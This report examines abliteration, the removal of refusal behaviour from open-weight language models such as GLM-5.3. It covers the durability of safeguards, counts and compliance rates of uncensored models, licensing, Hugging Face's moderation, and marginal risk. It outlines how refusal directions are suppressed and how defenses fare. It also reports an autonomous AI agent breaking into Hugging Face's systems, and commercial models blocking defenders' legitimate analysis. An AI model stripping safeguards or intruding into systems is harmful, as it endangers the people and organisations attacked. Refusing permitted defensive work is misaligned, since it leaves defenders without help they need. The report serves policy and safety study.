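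A model can have dangerous abilities without causing harm. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments. GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, which excludes most casual users, though not anyone able to rent it. Defenders can also use the model to find flaws before attackers do, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument is summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), says that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may have no way to tell which model an attacker ran in private.

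The strength of the third claim therefore depends on the model. There was already good evidence in 2024 that refusals are easy to remove, but Arditi and colleagues thought the danger from the models that existed then was probably low. The edit has much the same effect on GLM-5.3, which can do far more than those models could.

### Whether safeguards can last

Building refusals in from the start of training can make them harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of a small model, SmolLM2, each trained on a different mixture of text. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on passages that software had classed as safe. The others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary accounts, with or without labels marking harmful material and examples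 of an assistant refusing. The researchers added four ordinary models for comparison and gave all ten 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after suppressing the refusal direction. They suppressed it while the models were running, without changing the stored weights.

Before suppression, the version trained only on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it answered many of them afterward. The version that combined every ingredient still refused most of them. A model's refusal rate in an ordinary safety test is therefore a poor predictor of how well its refusals will survive tampering. The researchers suggest that varied training spreads refusal across more of the model's internal activity, so that removing one direction leaves much of it in place.

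The result is promising but preliminary, because SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters and the researchers tried only one simple form of suppression. One of the ordinary models, from the Qwen3 family, lost no refusals in their test, but when Young edited Qwen3 8B with a more thorough program, it refused only 25 of 100 harmful requests. A stronger edit might also defeat the combined recipe.

Other researchers have tried to harden models after their initial training. In a 2026 review of this work, Young describes a team that repeatedly suppressed the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B during training, so that the model learned to refuse without it. Attacks on that direction then succeeded 10 percent of the time, down from 53 percent. Another group trained models to give longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more of the answer. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10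 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models. A third approach lets the edited model answer but makes most of its answers to hazardous requests false. This might frustrate attackers, but it could also mislead people with a legitimate reason to ask.

However, Young cites a 2026 finding that abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time against several defenses designed to resist further training, compared with 99 percent on an undefended model.

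There is still a good case for hardened open-weight models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that open weights give users a base that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research requires them. A hardened model would keep these advantages, and most users would never notice the protection. The protection would also stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove it. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3, according to Vonk, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. A defense that raised that cost many times over would deter some people even if it could still be broken.

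Once one person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anyone can download it without repeating the work. A defense for open weights must therefore withstand the most capable person willing to publish an edited copy, which is much harder than stopping a typical user. Z.ai said it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish testing and strengthening its safeguards, but modified versions were online within days of the release.

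## How the models spread and how licensors and hosts responded

### How many uncensored models there are

Sixteen months after FailSpy's first release, Hugging Face hosted 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or cards contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). They came from 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million downloads in total. Labonne's account ranked sixth by downloads and FailSpy's eleventh. Growth was steepest in the second half of 2024, just after both had published their first abliterated models, and had slowed somewhat by the time of the count.

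These repositories were still a small part of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million models. Their combined downloads only slightly exceeded the 38.4 million of one popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of users is unknown because Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but does not publish how many people made them. Someone who runs a model on a rented server may download it again for every new server. The total also excludes 837 repositories without download figures, and it does not count people who use a model through an app that someone else runs.

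It is harder to tell whether people mainly downloaded compressed copies. Sokhansanj writes that GGUF files, the usual format for running such copies on an ordinary computer, had 2.76 million downloads, but his chart shows 24.5 million. He also counted any repository that didn't state a compression level as uncompressed.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) separated original models from copies. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through every upload by 15 prolific publishers. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates, and the model rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

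Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 repositories includes copies, so its nearest equivalent in 10a Labs' data is the total of 12,182 originals, copies and merges, not the 3,471 originals alone. 10a Labs collected data for six months longer and used more search terms, but left out models from 2023, such as Hartford's early ones.

Both methods can also misclassify models. Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". A model trained to play fictional characters may refuse harmful requests as often as the model it came from, but his search would still have counted it. He later filtered out other kinds of software, such as image generators, but didn't check whether anyone had weakened a model's refusals. 10a Labs tried to check this with GPT-5, but nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with a person's, so its error rate is unknown.

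Other counts vary just as much. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 uncensored models using software trained on a small set of known examples, according to 10a Labs. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the platform had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026.

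| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models identified by trained software | about 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies and merges, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags for removed safeguards | over 6,500 |

NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, counted more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Puresource News. After Weidmann released Heretic, his program that automates abliteration, in late 2025, the monthly output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 to 338, by 10a Labs' count. These totals are imprecise, but the trend is clearly upward.

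### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj also gave unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In his preprint, the modified models complied with 74.1 percent of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8 percent. For the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), he graded the answers with GPT-5 instead of a smaller model, and the rates became 80.0 and 19.2 percent. The later figures are probably more accurate, because GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300 answers, compared with 89.0 percent for the earlier grader. However, he was the only person who checked the sample.

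In the preprint, the modified models complied with 35 to 96 percent of requests. The lowest rate came from an abliterated 51-billion-parameter model, which complied less often than an unmodified DeepSeek model that had a rate of 41 percent. The DeepSeek model raised the average for the unmodified group, and the other four models in that group complied with only 13 percent of requests.

The sample favored large, recent models and took one from each family, so it may not represent what people usually download. Some prompts also asked for material that Chinese law restricts but that many people elsewhere would not consider harmful. The result is clearer for harmful instructions, such as a request to design a phishing message. Compliance with those rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

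### How copies outlast removal

The top five accounts had 60.6 percent of downloads, according to the body of Sokhansanj's paper. His abstract instead attributes over 60 percent to the top 5 percent of providers, which must be wrong, because 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8 percent of downloads. 10a Labs repeats the abstract's mistake and also misreports the figure as a share of models.

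10a Labs found similar concentration among the people who make compressed copies. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The largest alone made 36 percent, using a partly automated system that takes requests from users. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and uncensored ones are incidental to its work. The people who remove refusals are less concentrated, and 61 percent of them have published only one model.

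Deleting an original model often leaves its copies online. 10a Labs calculates an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, many of them under other people's accounts. Copies also exist outside Hugging Face, including in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. The instructions for 43 percent of these applications mention Ollama, and those for 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

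The average number of copies per original makes the typical model look harder to remove than it is. One publisher's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies. The other originals average around 1.9 copies each, and some probably have none. The best example of persistence is one of the three large copying accounts, which had 936 compressed copies and disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the models survive as copies elsewhere, but does not say who removed the account or how many of the 936 are still available.

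10a Labs suggests that acting against a few accounts that copy the models would affect more of the supply than acting against the people who edit them. That is probably true at first, but copying takes less skill than editing, so other people could take over the work. Closing an account that converts every kind of model would also remove thousands of harmless files.

### What Meta's license allows

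Meta had more reason to object than any other developer, since versions of Llama made up about half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data. But its Llama 3 license allows people to alter the model and distribute the result. They must include the license, credit Meta, begin the new model's name with "Llama 3" and follow the acceptable use policy. Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks these terms, and they must then delete the model.

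The 2024 policy restricts what people do with Llama 3 but does not specifically prohibit removing its refusals. FailSpy could therefore publish an edited copy without clearly breaking Meta's license, which is the license tagged on the cards. Labonne's Daredevil models seem to break the license's naming rule, which is unrelated to safety.

Meta closed this gap for later models. Its policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, prohibits intentionally removing safety measures. In May 2026, Meta reportedly sent a legal notice to the Heretic project. Action against a program's developer could slow the production of new abliterated models, but anyone who already has the program can keep using it.

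Meta's terms also apply to a shrinking share of uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. Most of these repositories contain versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict how people use them. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide use, and found little sign that people chose the models because they were Chinese.

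### Hugging Face's policy and the October removal

Hugging Face can act more directly than Meta because it stores the files. It can remove content and suspend or close accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, its content policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

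ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the rules, also requires users, apparently those in Australia, to take steps, before uploading a model, to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removed a model's refusals and added no other protection would probably not meet that requirement.

The rules on hacking are less clear. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for attacks. One user might use it to write malware, and another to write a murder scene. If the rule depends on what the publisher intended, moderators have little to go on except the model's name and card. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes consent, both to what users see and to how content represents people. That principle suits cases of harassment or fake sexual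 images better than it suits a text model that no longer refuses requests.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository, but a report opens a public discussion. The company removed at least one abliterated model in early October 2026, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same publisher was still available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. The publisher claimed that this model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

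Hugging Face also left up models that other publishers openly promoted for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, the removal did little for safety. It also gave publishers a reason to write less informative cards, since a model could be taken down if its card described its hacking ability but might stay up if the card called it "unrestricted". Hugging Face could instead decide which models to remove based on what they can do and how often they still refuse. Testing every upload would be expensive, but the company could start with edited copies of the few open-weight models that are already good at hacking.

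### Whether sharing the models adds to the danger

In 2024, much of the debate about open weights concerned marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. That July, NTIA used the same standard and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks.

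Arditi and colleagues had defended publishing their method on similar grounds. That defense was reasonable while the models could do little harm. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards gave malicious people significantly greater hacking abilities.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering the edited models to everyone is different. Heretic has narrowed that difference for small models, which a person can now edit with one command, but it remains large for a model like GLM-5.3, which is far more expensive to edit.

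There is some evidence of misuse, though it does not show how much abliteration contributed. Lin and colleagues describe an analysis of 212 real cases involving criminal AI services, which offered help with phishing and malicious code. Some of these services ran on uncensored models. Puresource News cites a Counter Extremism Project report about someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The claim shows interest in such models, but not that the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere.

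Weidmann, whose program made the edit easier, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He also maintains that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models can help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

10a Labs' survey of GitHub partly supports Weidmann. It classed 25 percent of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools make up another 16 percent. However, few of the applications appear to be for research, and a survey of public code cannot show what criminals build in private.

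Hartford's Dolphin models are used in 30 percent of the applications. 10a Labs attributes their popularity mainly to Ollama, where a developer can install one with a single command. The April 2024 card warned developers to add safeguards, but those who install through Ollama may never open it.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks. Whether she is right depends partly on how much legitimate work needs a model that never refuses. The best-known example of such work comes from Hugging Face.

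On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that it carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The staff then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the agent was running on OpenAI's models.

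Supporters of open weights quickly cited the case. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents it as clear evidence that open models make cyber defense easier. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* says the case revived the argument in Washington over restricting such models.

The breach is good evidence that defenders need open-weight models, but weak evidence that they need abliterated ones. None of these reports describes Hugging Face's copy of GLM 5.2 as edited, so a standard open-weight model was apparently enough. Companies with closed models could also relax their safeguards for trusted security teams. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But such a program helps only approved organizations,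 and a team dealing with a break-in may not have time to apply.

Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He said he wants researchers to look for a middle ground between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could customize a model without removing all its safeguards. This could suit a novelist or a security analyst who needs fewer refusals on one subject. It would not stop someone who wants no refusals at all, because they could still abliterate the customizable model.
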